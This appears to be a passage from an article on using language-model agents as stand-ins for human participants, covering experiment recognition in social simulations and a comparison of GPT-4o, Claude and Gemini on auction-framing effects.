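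A model that can name an experiment does not necessarily behave differently because of it. The best evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from a simulation of friendships. According to an old theory in social psychology, people avoid combinations such as being friends with two people who are enemies of each other. Agents that could recognise the theory from the prompt often cited it in their reasoning, and 61 per cent of their groups ended up balanced as it predicts. This fell to 34 per cent when agents had to work out who liked whom from conversation. Separate tests of each change showed that hiding the purpose had the largest effect, while letting the agents interact had almost none by itself.

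The same audit also tested a redesigned simulation of herding. In the original, the prompt told an agent how many others had chosen each answer to a question, while in the new version the agent had to gather their opinions from a discussion. Agents were then less likely to switch to other people's answers, and in some versions the herding disappeared. This may be because the agents no longer recognised the experiment, but it may also be because remarks in a conversation are less clear evidence than a count of answers. An agent that followed Bayes' rule could therefore have switched less even if it had never heard of the experiment.

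### Ranking designs before testing them on people

Shah and colleagues accept that simulated bidders can't predict revenue or how far people will overbid. They propose using several models to rank designs cheaply, then testing the most promising ones on people. An auction designer often needs to know only which of two designs people will handle better. Theory can't rank two designs that differ only in how the rules are described, because it predicts the same behaviour in both.

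Shah and colleagues tested language models on a known human result. People bid closer to their values in a sealed second-price auction if the instructions describe it as a rising clock that stops at each person's bid. The same change cut GPT-4o's error from 11.8 to 6.2 and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1, but raised Gemini's from 5.0 to 9.3. Shah and colleagues attribute the exception to Gemini already bidding close to its values, which left little room to improve. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not why Gemini's error nearly doubled. A researcher who tested only Gemini would have rejected a description that helps people.

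Shah and colleagues recommend first checking each model against known human rankings, and trusting a result only if several models agree. But most known rankings are published, so a model could pass the check because they were in its training data. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses a stricter check. It fits agents to people's choices in one version of a number game, then tests them on two altered versions, in which people choose differently.
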